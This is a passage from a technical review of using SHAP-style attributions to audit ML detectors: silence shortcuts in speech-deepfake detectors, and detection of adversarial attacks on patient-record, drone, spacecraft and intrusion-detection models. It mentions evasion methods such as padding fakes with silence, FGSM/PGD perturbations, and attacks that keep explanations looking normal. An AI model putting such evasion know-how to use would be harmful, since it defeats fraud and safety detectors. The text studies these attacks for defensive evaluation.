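Grinberg and colleagues also checked the earlier finding about vowels on full datasets, using their own attribution method. In the ASVspoof fakes, unstressed vowels mattered most. In fakes from In-the-Wild, a collection of recordings of public figures, all kinds of vowels mattered about equally. For genuine recordings, non-speech mattered most in both datasets.

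### Cutting out the silence

The strongest evidence that detectors relied on silence came from experiments that didn't use SHAP. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that genuine ASVspoof recordings tend to have much longer silences at the start and end than fakes. Text-to-speech systems usually produce no such silence, partly because their developers trim it from the training data. The researchers gave a small network only the length of each recording's opening silence, and it achieved an equal error rate of 15.1% on the test set.

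They then trained an LSTM on intact recordings and trimmed the silence from the test recordings alone. Its error rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

This experiment could exaggerate the detector's reliance on silence, because the LSTM had not been trained on recordings that begin so abruptly. Trimming the training recordings too lets it learn from the speech instead. Even then, the detectors couldn't replace the information they had been getting from silence. The LSTM's error was still 27.3%, and the error of two other networks rose from 5.9% to 27.2% and from 7.5% to 26.3%. The error of RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 ASVspoof challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when the researchers trained it on trimmed recordings.

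SHAP showed that PC-DARTS used non-speech in one recording, while the trimming experiments measured how much worse four other detectors performed across a whole test set. An auditor with only the SHAP result would have had good reason to try trimming but could not have predicted a fivefold rise in error.

Silence can be a legitimate clue. Müller and colleagues point out that real silence contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesizer may fail to reproduce. They object to detectors using the length of the silence, because it reflects how people prepared the dataset. The length is also easy to change. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker can fool detectors by adding silence to the beginning and end of a fake.

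### Whether newer detectors still do it

Many newer detectors start from a large model that has already learned from hundreds or thousands of hours of speech. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, used one called WavLM Base, left it unchanged, and trained a small classifier on each of its 12 layers in turn. They tried all four combinations of intact and trimmed recordings. One version of the classifier for layer 4 had these equal error rates on ASVspoof 2019:

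| Training recordings | Error on intact test recordings | Error on trimmed test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming only the test recordings added 6.3 points. Retraining on trimmed recordings removed 1.8 of those points, which suggests that most of the rise came from losing useful information and the rest from unfamiliar input. The classifier trained without silence hardly reacted to whether silence was present. Layer 4 was also the least affected layer. Trimming only the test recordings added up to 19.9 points at other layers.

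These figures may be too low, because the trimming left some silence behind. A classifier that used only measurements of the remaining silence beat chance, with an error of around 33–36%. Stricter trimming had a larger effect, but it may also have cut quiet speech.

Trimming both sets affected the attacks very differently. The error on A10 rose from about 3–4.5% to 20–29%, while A17 became slightly easier to detect. A10 combines two well-known speech-synthesis models, Tacotron 2 and WaveRNN. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) added a classifier based only on patterns of silence to a set of speech-based ones. The silence classifier gave very strong evidence that speech from this same combination was fake, while the speech-based classifiers had given only weak evidence.

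Outside the benchmark, a longer opening silence can indicate a fake rather than a genuine recording. In the ASVspoof test set, the median opening silence was 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes. In In-the-Wild, it was zero for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Training and testing on trimmed recordings reduced the error on In-the-Wild at most layers, by about four points at layer 5. Trimming only the test recordings made little difference.

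In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested a detector built on XLS-R, another large speech model. They altered the non-speech intervals, the frequency content and the signal energy. Altering the non-speech intervals changed the detector's performance the most.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of attributions with an intervention. The researchers applied Integrated Gradients, a method related to GradientSHAP, to three detectors trained on the newer ASVspoof 5 data. They labelled the most influential moments in 100 recordings by hand. AASIST seemed to rely on silence and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall spectrum.

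They then replaced most of the internal signal during silences with the average for genuine silence. At its original threshold, AASIST went from accepting 4% of fakes to 99.99%, while CA-MHFA barely changed. Both results fit the attributions. However, SLS went from accepting 4% to 47%, even though its attributions had been higher in voiced speech than in silence.

Despite the 99.99% figure, AASIST kept most of its ability to separate fake from genuine speech after the original silence was replaced. Its equal error rate, which allows for a new threshold, rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%. The replacement strongly shifted the scores of both genuine and fake recordings towards "genuine" but left their order mostly intact. Smoothing over loud speech sounds raised the equal error rate much more, to 17.81%. Staněk and colleagues attribute this increase to AASIST reacting to the unnatural edit.

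Current detectors can still have this weakness, but its size varies with the detector and the data. Removing silence before training partly fixes it but somewhat lowers benchmark accuracy.

### Properties with no place in the signal

Attributions over time can locate the opening silence because it has a definite position. They represent frequency and overall loudness badly, since these are properties of a whole stretch of signal.

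Take two sine waves of the same height, each with eight readings. The slow wave completes one cycle and the fast wave completes two. A simple detector can tell them apart by adding up the squared differences between neighbouring readings, because a fast wave changes more at each step:

$$f(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{8} (x_t - x_{t-1})^2$$

To avoid an edge, treat the last reading as the neighbour of the first. The slow wave scores 2.34 and the fast wave scores 8, so a threshold of 5 separates them perfectly. With a zero baseline, Shapley values split each product of two neighbouring readings equally between them, which gives

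$$\phi_t = x_t\,(2x_t - x_{t-1} - x_{t+1}).$$

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |
| Attribution | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Fast wave | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Attribution | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The attributions are exact and add up correctly, but they make the detector appear to depend on steps 2, 4, 6 and 8 of the fast wave. If the same wave starts a quarter of a cycle later, it still scores 8, but all the attribution moves to the other four steps.

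Suppose a second detector measures loudness by adding up the squared readings. On the fast wave, its attributions are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the same pattern as the frequency detector's at half the size. An auditor could not tell from the two maps that one detector measures frequency and the other loudness.

In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) tested whether this happens with trained networks. They ran ten experiments on simulated series with one variable. In four, the class depended on a distinctive shape that filled a fifth of the series. In the other six, it depended on a latent property, meaning one that describes the whole wave: its frequency, amplitude or phase (where in its cycle it starts). They explained the classifiers with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies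 of the input.

All four methods systematically failed to give relevant results for the latent patterns. Inaccurate classifiers were mostly not the cause. *What about the Latent Space?* reports that the six network designs classified 91–97% of series correctly by frequency and 92–100% by amplitude. The cause is less clear for phase, because the two ordinary LSTM versions scored barely above chance, and an explanation can't find a pattern that the network hasn't learned.

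The researchers advise comparing several methods. If the maps make no sense, they suggest looking for a similar series that the model puts in the other class, so that an auditor can see what differs. An auditor can also calculate the suspected property and feed it to the model as an input, so that the property can receive its own attribution.

A spectrogram partly does this because it gives each frequency a row, which let the first SHAP study report a difference between 0.5 and 0.6 kHz. Other methods keep the model unchanged and assign credit to different features of the signal. *timeXplain* (2020) extends SHAP-style explanations to frequencies and statistical properties. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) does something similar for Integrated Gradients, and its tests include a model that estimates heart rate from a wearable sensor. The analyst still has to guess which kind of property matters.

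In the example, such a method would assign the fast wave's whole score of 8 to its two-cycle component. But it would also assign the loudness detector's whole score of 4 to that component, because the wave contains nothing else. To tell the detectors apart, the auditor has to change the frequency while keeping the loudness fixed, and see whether the score changes.

Silence presents the same difficulty, because a large attribution to the first second of a recording doesn't show whether the detector uses the length of the silence or the faint noise in it. Only the length is clearly an accident of the dataset. Trimming the silence removes both, so it can't separate them either. Zhang and colleagues therefore also masked the silence, which removes its content but keeps its duration. They found that the proportion of silence mattered for detecting text-to-speech, while the content of the silence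 mattered for detecting voice conversion, which starts from a real recording and keeps the speaker's pauses.

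## Hospital records: detecting altered patient histories

The bank and speech studies audited models over many inputs. A hospital might also want to detect when somebody has altered a few entries in a single patient's record to change a model's prediction. Watson and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, see money as a likely motive, because billing fraud is already widespread in US healthcare and a model's output could influence payments or the approval of a valuable drug. They tried to detect altered records from SHAP values, an idea that came from image classification.

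### Attributions as a signature

An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector to recognise such images from their attributions.

The detection method is based on a theory about why adversarial attacks work. Some features a classifier uses, such as the wheels of a car, are hard to change without visibly changing the image. Others are faint patterns that predict the class well but can appear or vanish after tiny changes to the pixels. A small attack can alter only the faint patterns, so the classifier's decision on an altered image should depend on an unusual mix of features.

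The researchers used DeepSHAP to calculate attributions for the neurons in the classifier's second-to-last layer rather than for the pixels, because those neurons represent more complex features. In their classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, that layer has 64 neurons. Each neuron gets one attribution for each of the ten classes, so every image has a signature of 640 numbers. They then trained a second network to distinguish the signatures of about 19,500 normal images from those of about 10,100 attacked ones.

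In one example, an attack made the classifier label a picture of a car as a cat. The altered picture's signature kept two of the five bands typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats.

A detector that uses SHAP attributions can catch an altered record only if the attributions are unusual for a patient with that predicted risk. Any attack that changes a prediction also changes the attributions, because they add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If the baseline risk of death is 0.3 and an attack moves a patient's predicted risk from 0.2 to 0.8, the sum of the attributions goes from −0.1 to 0.5. But the detector receives only the altered record, so it can't compare the two sums.

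Evidence that attributions change under attack is therefore not enough. *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, for example, reports that SHAP's feature rankings shifted considerably after an attack on network-traffic data. This fits the theory, but the new rankings might still be normal for the new predictions.

Fidel and colleagues showed that their signatures could separate attacked images from normal ones. Their detector scored a random attacked photograph higher than a random normal one 96.6% of the time, and did the same for handwritten digits 96.7% of the time. When they left one kind of attack out of the training data and tested the detector on it, the figures were 96.5% for photographs and 97.3% for digits. The omitted attacks may still have resembled those in the training data, because the researchers counted the same algorithm as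 a different kind of attack if it measured the size of the change differently.

### How RETAIN weighs a patient's history

Unlike photographs, patient histories consist largely of separate events, and many entries are either present or absent. *RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent model for such records that also shows how much each visit contributed to a prediction. In the main experiment, each visit was a list of diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, each marked 1 if staff had recorded it and 0 if they had not.

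RETAIN multiplies the codes of visit $j$ by learned weights to get a vector $v_j$. Two recurrent networks then read the visits backwards, from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit a single weight, $\alpha_j$, and these weights add up to 1. The other gives each visit a vector $\beta_j$ that scales the components of $v_j$ separately. RETAIN combines the visits as

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \beta_j \odot v_j$$

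where $\odot$ means multiplying component by component. It calculates the prediction from $c$.

Because $c$ is a weighted sum, Choi and colleagues could write a formula for the contribution of each code in each visit. If $x_{j,k}$ is code $k$ in visit $j$, and $w_k$ is the vector that the model assigns to that code, the contribution is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W(\beta_j \odot w_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

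where $W$ holds the weights of the final prediction step. This formula treats $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ as fixed, although changing a code can change them too.

Suppose a patient has three visits, each with a weight of 1/3, and somebody alters the oldest. If the change makes that visit's weight four times as large as each of the others, the weights become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This halves the contributions of the two untouched visits. One altered code can therefore disturb the attributions of the whole history, which could help a detector but also makes the altered entry harder to find.

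### The records and the attack

Watson and Al Moubayed trained RETAIN on two collections of records. MIMIC-III covers 53,423 adult admissions to intensive care at a Boston hospital, with an average of 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory measurements per admission. RETAIN predicted with 81% accuracy whether a patient would die.

The other collection, Henan-Renmin, has 110,300 patients but only 62 features for each, taken from basic examinations and clinical tests. RETAIN predicted high blood pressure in this dataset with 73% accuracy. Watson and Al Moubayed don't mention repeated visits for these patients, so MIMIC-III is the clearer test of detection in sequential data.

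The records were altered with the Longitudinal AdVersarial Attack (LAVA), a published method that makes few changes and avoids those a medical expert would easily notice. RETAIN's accuracy fell from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin.

The attack didn't always work, since RETAIN still classified more than four in ten altered records correctly. Fidel and colleagues had kept only the attacks that succeeded, which probably made detection easier, because an alteration that fails to change the prediction may barely change the attributions.

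### Two kinds of detector

Watson and Al Moubayed expected a model to give more importance to the altered parts of its input. They calculated attributions with GradientSHAP and trained detectors to tell altered records from genuine ones. Because a detector can use any consistent difference in the attributions, its accuracy doesn't show whether altered entries receive more attribution.

Deleted entries are a likely exception. If the baseline is an empty record, a deleted diagnosis gets almost no attribution. The detector would have to identify the deletion from its effect on other entries.

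The supervised detector is a small neural network trained on the attributions of genuine and altered records. It takes the attributions for a complete history at once, whereas some detectors for drones follow them from one moment to the next.

The other kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. Watson and Al Moubayed trained theirs only on the attributions of genuine records. It should rebuild unfamiliar attributions badly, so a large error suggests an attack. This method could in principle detect previously unseen attacks, but the researchers still needed altered records to train a separate classifier that decided which errors were suspicious. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which represents each input as a probability distribution instead of a fixed set of numbers.

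The comparison method was kernel density, an existing method that uses no attributions. It measures how common the activity in the model's last hidden layer is, and a simple classifier uses that measurement to decide whether the patient history was altered.

| Detector | Input | Accuracy on MIMIC-III | Accuracy on Henan-Renmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | Attributions | 77% | 81% |
| Autoencoder | Attributions | 65% | 53% |
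| Variational autoencoder | Attributions | 66% | 53% |
| Kernel density | Hidden-layer activity | 67% | 67% |

On Henan-Renmin, the two autoencoders were barely better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time if half the test records were altered. Kernel density beat both of them on both datasets. Watson and Al Moubayed suggest that LAVA is hard to detect because it changes the SHAP values less than the attacks on medical images do.

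The supervised detector beat kernel density by 10 and 14 points, but this doesn't show that the attributions were responsible. Kernel density reduces each record to a measure of how common its hidden-layer activity is, while the supervised network can learn from every attribution separately. A fairer comparison would be to train the same network on the raw records, or on the hidden-layer activity, using the same altered examples. Without this test, a hospital can't tell whether SHAP values are worth calculating.

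It is also unclear what the supervised detector learned to flag. Watson and Al Moubayed describe unaltered samples as the genuine class, but they also write that their supervised detectors are meant to flag genuine inputs that the model misclassifies. RETAIN misclassifies 19% of unaltered MIMIC-III records. If the detector flagged those records as well, it would be of little use to an investigator looking for tampering.

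### Attacks the detector has not seen

Watson and Al Moubayed conclude that their method generalises to new attacks without retraining. Their evidence comes from chest X-rays, not patient histories. They attacked an X-ray classifier in two ways, one that limits the largest change to any pixel and one that limits the total squared change. They then trained detectors on one attack and tested them on both.

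| Detector | Accuracy on the same attack | Accuracy on the other attack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised network | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Autoencoder | 79% | 77–79% |
| Variational autoencoder | 85–88% | 86–88% |
| Kernel density | 83–84% | 66–72% |

The supervised network was almost perfect on the attack it was trained on and close to chance on the other. Fidel and colleagues' supervised detector performed much better on attacks left out of its training. One likely reason is that they trained it on many attacks, so it couldn't rely on the peculiarities of one.

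On patient histories, Watson and Al Moubayed tested only one attack, LAVA, so they couldn't measure how well detectors transfer to other attacks. The variational autoencoder transferred best on X-rays but was right on only 66% and 53% of patient records. The supervised detector was more accurate on those records but failed to transfer on X-rays. A hospital therefore has little reason to trust either detector against new kinds of attack.

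### Normal attributions depend on the model

Both kinds of detector learn what attributions look like for one trained model. If the hospital updates that model, the attributions for genuine records may change.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured this by training the same image networks repeatedly with small changes, such as a new random seed or a different order of training examples. They then trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks a set of attributions came from. If the classifier is right a fraction $M$ of the time, the consistency of the pair is

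$$1 - 2\,|M - 0.5|.$$

Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. The average was about 0.33.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, repeated the test on several medical datasets, and the results varied widely. Consistency was above 0.5 for two simple networks trained on diabetes records. It was only 0.024 for the one recurrent model, an LSTM that predicts death from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same Boston hospital. The classifier therefore identified the right LSTM almost 99% of the time. Training ten of these LSTMs together, with a penalty for producing distinguishable attributions, raised consistency to only 0.10.

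The measure doesn't show how large the differences were, because a classifier can exploit small ones. But a supervised attribution-based detector is also a classifier, so it might mistake the effects of a routine model update for an attack. To be safe, the hospital would have to retrain or at least retest the detector after every update.

Random sampling can add further variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found that SHAP explanations of a confident credit decision varied substantially between reruns, partly because of such sampling.

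### How many alarms would be real

An accuracy of 77% may be less useful than it sounds, because altered records are probably rare. Suppose the detector correctly classifies 77% of altered records and 77% of genuine ones, and somebody has altered one record in 1,000. Watson and Al Moubayed report only overall accuracy, so the equal rates are an assumption, as is the share of altered records.

A million records would then include 1,000 altered ones and 999,000 genuine ones. The detector would catch 770 of the altered records but also flag 23% of the genuine ones, or 229,770, so only about one in 300 flagged records would be altered.

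The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the share of attacks caught. That share is fixed at 77% in the table, although in practice a stricter threshold would usually lower it.

| False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 770 | 229,770 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 770 | 49,950 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 770 | 999 | 44% |

Fidel and colleagues report high detection rates for most attacks on images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even if a detector did as well on patient records, it would raise nearly 50,000 false alarms, and the real ones would be hard to find among them.

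A larger share of the alarms would be real if tampering were more common. With one altered record in 20 and the original 23% false-alarm rate, that share would be about 15%. Investigators could also use the detector to choose which records to check by hand. With one altered record in 1,000, a flagged record is about 3.3 times as likely to be altered as one picked at random, which helps somewhat if they already planned to check a sample.

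These figures also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an attack can change a prediction while the explanation still looks normal (*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*).

### Speed and reliability on clinical models

An attribution-based detector needs attributions for every record it checks, and for many more during training. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six common attribution methods on MIMIC-IV records to test whether they are fast and faithful enough for clinical models.

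The models predicted death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, the researchers trained a recurrent model called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. This gave nine combinations of model and task.

They estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and concluded that both methods are computationally infeasible for such models. At that rate, KernelSHAP would take about eight seconds per sample, so a hospital could still use it to examine a few suspicious records. Screening every patient, or producing enough attributions to train a detector, would be much harder.

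To measure faithfulness, Fan and colleagues removed the features that each method ranked as important and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. They also removed the features ranked as unimportant, which should make little difference. A good method scores well on both tests. The researchers included a random ranking for comparison and used about 1,000 random samples because some methods were slow.

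| Method | Combinations in which it beat the random ranking |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Chefer combines a model's attention weights with gradients, so it applies only to the six combinations that have attention. GIM is a gradient method adapted to transformers. Fan and colleagues judged GIM, DeepLIFT and LIME unreliable because each did worse than the random ranking at least twice.

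All three comparisons that DeepLIFT lost were on models with attention. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, so although it worked for Fidel and colleagues on images, it could be a poor choice for a patient model with attention, such as RETAIN.

KernelSHAP was reliable but slow. Integrated Gradients was more faithful than KernelSHAP in seven of the nine combinations and took less time than LIME. Chefer was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients and beat it in four of six combinations.

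Fan and colleagues tested neither GradientSHAP nor RETAIN, but their strong results for Integrated Gradients, a close relative of GradientSHAP, give some support to Watson and Al Moubayed's choice of method. Watson and Al Moubayed didn't report a detector that used RETAIN's own contribution formula, which would take less computation because the model already calculates the attention weights for every prediction.

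## Drone guidance: detecting attacks during flight

A drone that misreads its surroundings may crash within seconds, which leaves less time to check a suspicious input than a hospital has to check a suspicious record. Hickling, Aouf and Spencer tried to detect attacks on a simulated drone as it flew in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best detector tracked how the attributions changed from one step to the next.

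The drone had to avoid obstacles on its way to a goal 20 metres ahead. At each step, its steering network received the goal's bearing and distance and five depth images, in which each pixel gives the distance to whatever is in front of the drone. Convolutional layers and a GRU reduced the images to 48 numbers. The remaining layers combined these with the goal's bearing and distance to set the forward speed and rate of turn.

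Without attacks, the drone completed its test course 80% of the time, or 97% with an added rule that pushed it away from obstacles. When attacks made small changes to the depth images for five steps at a time, it completed the course 35% of the time.

### Three detectors

Hickling and colleagues calculated attributions with DeepSHAP. They used the attributions for the rate of turn because the drone almost always flew at full speed, so the attributions for speed varied little.

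A simple fully connected network, the kind of detector that Fidel and colleagues had used on images, was right only 56% of the time.

The researchers then treated the pixel attributions as images and gave the five most recent to a convolutional network. They expected the attributions to follow the edges of obstacles in normal flight, and an attack to shift some of the attribution to the altered pixels. This detector reached 80%, but it needed more than 300,000 attributions at every step. The paper gives the computing time as about 21 seconds in one place and 13.33 seconds in another. At 21 seconds, the detector could check the drone only once per flight.

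The third detector was an LSTM that took as input the attributions for the GRU's 48 outputs over ten steps, 480 numbers in all. It was right 91% of the time on validation data and 90% on test data.

| Detector | Attributions it reads | Accuracy | Time to compute attributions | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Pixels | 56% | 13.14 s | 0.056 s |
| Convolutional | Pixels, five steps | 80% | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
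| LSTM | 48 hidden values, ten steps | 90–91% | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The steering network takes about 0.05 seconds to choose an action, so the LSTM detector can keep up with it. The LSTM detector is more accurate than the convolutional one, but the difference may be partly due to the data. The LSTM needed unbroken sequences, so the researchers collected new examples for it from simulated flights.

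### Attributions at a hidden layer

To get attributions for the GRU's outputs, Hickling and colleagues split the steering network into two parts. The first part turns the images into the 48 hidden values, $h_1$ to $h_{48}$. The second part calculates the rate of turn from these values and the goal's position. They applied SHAP to the second part alone, with the hidden values and the two position inputs as players. The detector does not use the two position attributions because the attacks alter only the images.

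DeepSHAP has to work back from the output through all the convolutional layers to calculate SHAP values for pixels, but it can stop at the GRU if it calculates them for hidden values instead. The images still have to pass forward through the convolutional layers, but the steering network already does this to steer the drone.

The disadvantage is that an operator can no longer see which part of the image was suspect. In a pixel map of the drone approaching a column, the right side of the column favoured a right turn and the left side favoured a left turn. An operator could notice if a patch of empty space had a similar influence. But a hidden value has no position in the image and can depend on any part of all five images. An investigator could still compute a pixel map after an alarm, but probably too late to help during the flight.

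### Whether the detector needs SHAP

A detector could also read the 48 hidden values directly. Hickling and colleagues didn't test one, so their results, like those from the hospital records, don't show whether SHAP improved detection.

In principle, the attributions can't contain any information about an attack that is missing from the hidden values and the goal's position. SHAP calculates them from those numbers, a fixed network and fixed background data. If the second half of the network were linear, each attribution would just be a hidden value shifted and rescaled, and an LSTM could easily learn to do that shifting and rescaling.

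Attributions can also lose information. Suppose the rate of turn is $3h_1$, a second hidden value $h_2$ has no effect on it, and both baselines are zero. An attack moves $h_1$ from 0.2 to 0.4 and $h_2$ from 0.1 to 0.9. The attribution to $h_1$ rises from 0.6 to 1.2, but the attribution to $h_2$ stays at zero, although $h_2$ changed four times as much as $h_1$.

SHAP might still help because the real network isn't linear. The same change in a hidden value may affect the network's output a lot near an obstacle and hardly at all in open space. SHAP attributions show that difference directly, which could make it easier for the detector to learn to recognize attacks from limited examples. But if the same LSTM did as well using the hidden values and the goal's position instead, the drone could skip the SHAP calculation, which takes 0.019 of the detector's 0.020 seconds.

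### What 90% accuracy could mean

The researchers collected 15,000 normal and 15,000 attacked examples for the LSTM but reported only overall accuracy. If the test data were also evenly split, an accuracy of 90% means that the share of normal steps wrongly flagged and the share of attacks missed add up to 20%, so the detector could miss anywhere from none to a fifth of the attacks.

The drone's training runs averaged 16 steps, including those that ended in a crash. If the drone checked every step, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean one or two false alarms per flight. They would probably come in clusters, because each ten-step window shares nine steps with the next. In real use, attacks would also be much rarer than one step in two, so most alarms could be false, as with the hospital detectors.

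Some attacks may be undetectable from attributions because they barely affect the steering. Even at the strongest settings, only 61.1% of attacks changed the steering decision by the 33% that the researchers counted as success. They suggest that this limited the convolutional detector, and its reported accuracy of 80% is consistent with that explanation. On data split evenly between attacks and non-attacks, a detector that caught exactly those successful attacks and raised no false alarms would be 80.6% accurate. The LSTM must have caught more, since 90% accuracy on such data requires catching at least 80% of attacks.

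A ten-step window also has drawbacks. If an attack began before the window, the detector has no pre-attack attributions to compare with. Ordinary flying also changes the attributions, for example when the drone turns to avoid a column. Because the attacks in the flight test lasted only five steps, a useful detector has to respond while much of its window is still normal. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many steps pass before the detector responds.

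Hickling and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with other detectors are only approximate. They cite a 2018 method by Xiang and colleagues that reached about 70%, but its task was to find a path on a two-dimensional map. Lin and colleagues (2017) report over 99%, after excluding attacks that failed. Tekgul and colleagues (2022) also have higher detection rates, but they judge whole flights or allow several chances to detect an attack.

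All the drone experiments took place in a simulator, and all the attacks came from one family. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) changes every pixel slightly in the direction that worsens the network's output, and the Basic Iterative Method repeats this several times. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks, which had defeated the supervised detector for chest X-rays. The simulated attacker also changed the depth images directly, while a real one would have to interfere with the laser scanner that produces them or with the drone's software.

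Even a correct alarm doesn't give the drone a safe action to take, a problem Hickling and colleagues leave to future research. *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) describes how Lin and colleagues' method offers one. The method predicts what the camera should show and compares the actions the model would choose for the predicted and actual images. If it detects an attack, the model acts on the predicted image.

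### The same idea for spacecraft

The laboratory has since applied SHAP-based detectors to a simulated Mars lander and to spacecraft docking. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation*, Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2023) used a network that estimates a satellite's position and orientation from a single image. For each of the network's nine outputs, they calculated attributions for the 1,000 values in a hidden layer. An LSTM then processed the nine lists of attributions one after another, so each step in its sequence was an output rather than a point in time.

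The reported average detection accuracy is 99.21% in simulation and 96.29% on laboratory photographs of a scale model. These figures match the averages for the three weakest of the five attack strengths. Averaging all five would give about 99.5% and 97.8%. Accuracy was lowest, at 90.44%, for the weakest attack on the photographs.

These results are encouraging because the detector learned from synthetic images but still worked on real photographs. They also suggest that a detector doesn't always need to follow attributions over time. However, the researchers used only FGSM attacks and didn't test a detector on the raw hidden values.

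The laboratory test also contained many attacks. Each had a 20% chance of starting and then continued for the next ten images. If that chance applied to every unattacked image, roughly 70% of the images were under attack. At the weakest attack strength, the detector would have flagged about a third of the normal images if all its errors were false alarms.

### Intrusion detectors under attack

Recurrent networks can also detect intrusions in a computer network, and an intruder may disguise the traffic to evade them. *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) studied an LSTM and a GRU that classify traffic as normal or as one of nine kinds of intrusion, such as password cracking and ransomware. Each input was a window of five consecutive traffic records, and the models classified the last one.

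The researchers altered the inputs with FGSM and with a stronger method, projected gradient descent (PGD), which makes repeated small changes. At the setting shown here, they limited the changes to 0.1 of a feature's standard deviation.

| Input | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96% | 96% |
| Altered with FGSM | 61% | 51% |
| Altered with PGD | 33% | 35% |

The 96% may be slightly too high because a test window could share four of its five records with a training window. The researchers had cut the records into overlapping windows before dividing them at random into training and test sets. The losses under attack may also differ somewhat on real networks, because the researchers changed the models' input numbers, and real traffic may not be able to produce the altered values.

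To see how the explanations changed, Maseno and colleagues calculated SHAP values for each input before and after alteration. They measured the average change in attribution, which they call drift:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left| \phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x') \right|$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered version and $F$ is the number of features. In most cases, only 0 to 40% of the most influential features stayed the same after the input was altered.

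They then built detectors from these measurements. One applied fixed thresholds to the drift and the overlap, and another was a logistic regression trained on several measures of change. Each score below is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds, KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.82 | 0.75 |
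| Logistic regression, KernelSHAP, 100 samples | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Fixed thresholds, GradientSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The 2,000-sample test is more reliable. Maseno and colleagues conclude that drift is a useful additional signal but not a complete defence.

Even that conclusion is generous, because an input in the 100-sample test counted as adversarial only if altering it had changed the model's prediction. The "normal" examples were therefore also altered inputs, but the attack had failed on them. The larger test seems to have used the same rule. Its reported error rates imply that about 37% of the LSTM's examples and 47% of the GRU's counted as adversarial, almost exactly the shares of altered inputs whose predictions changed.

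The detectors also need the original version of each input to calculate drift, but the operator of a working network has only the traffic that arrived. Anyone who had both versions could run the model on each and see whether the prediction had changed, without using SHAP. The drone detector compares attributions across successive steps of the same flight, so it needs no clean copy of the images.

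## Industrial plants: locating the manipulated sensor

The detectors for patient records, drones and network traffic used attributions to flag suspect inputs. In an industrial plant, an ordinary anomaly detector can raise the alarm, but operators then have to find which of dozens of instruments caused it. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested whether SHAP and similar methods could help operators find that instrument. An industrial control system (ICS), the computers and instruments that run a plant, reads sensors such as level gauges and sends commands to actuators such as pumps and valves.

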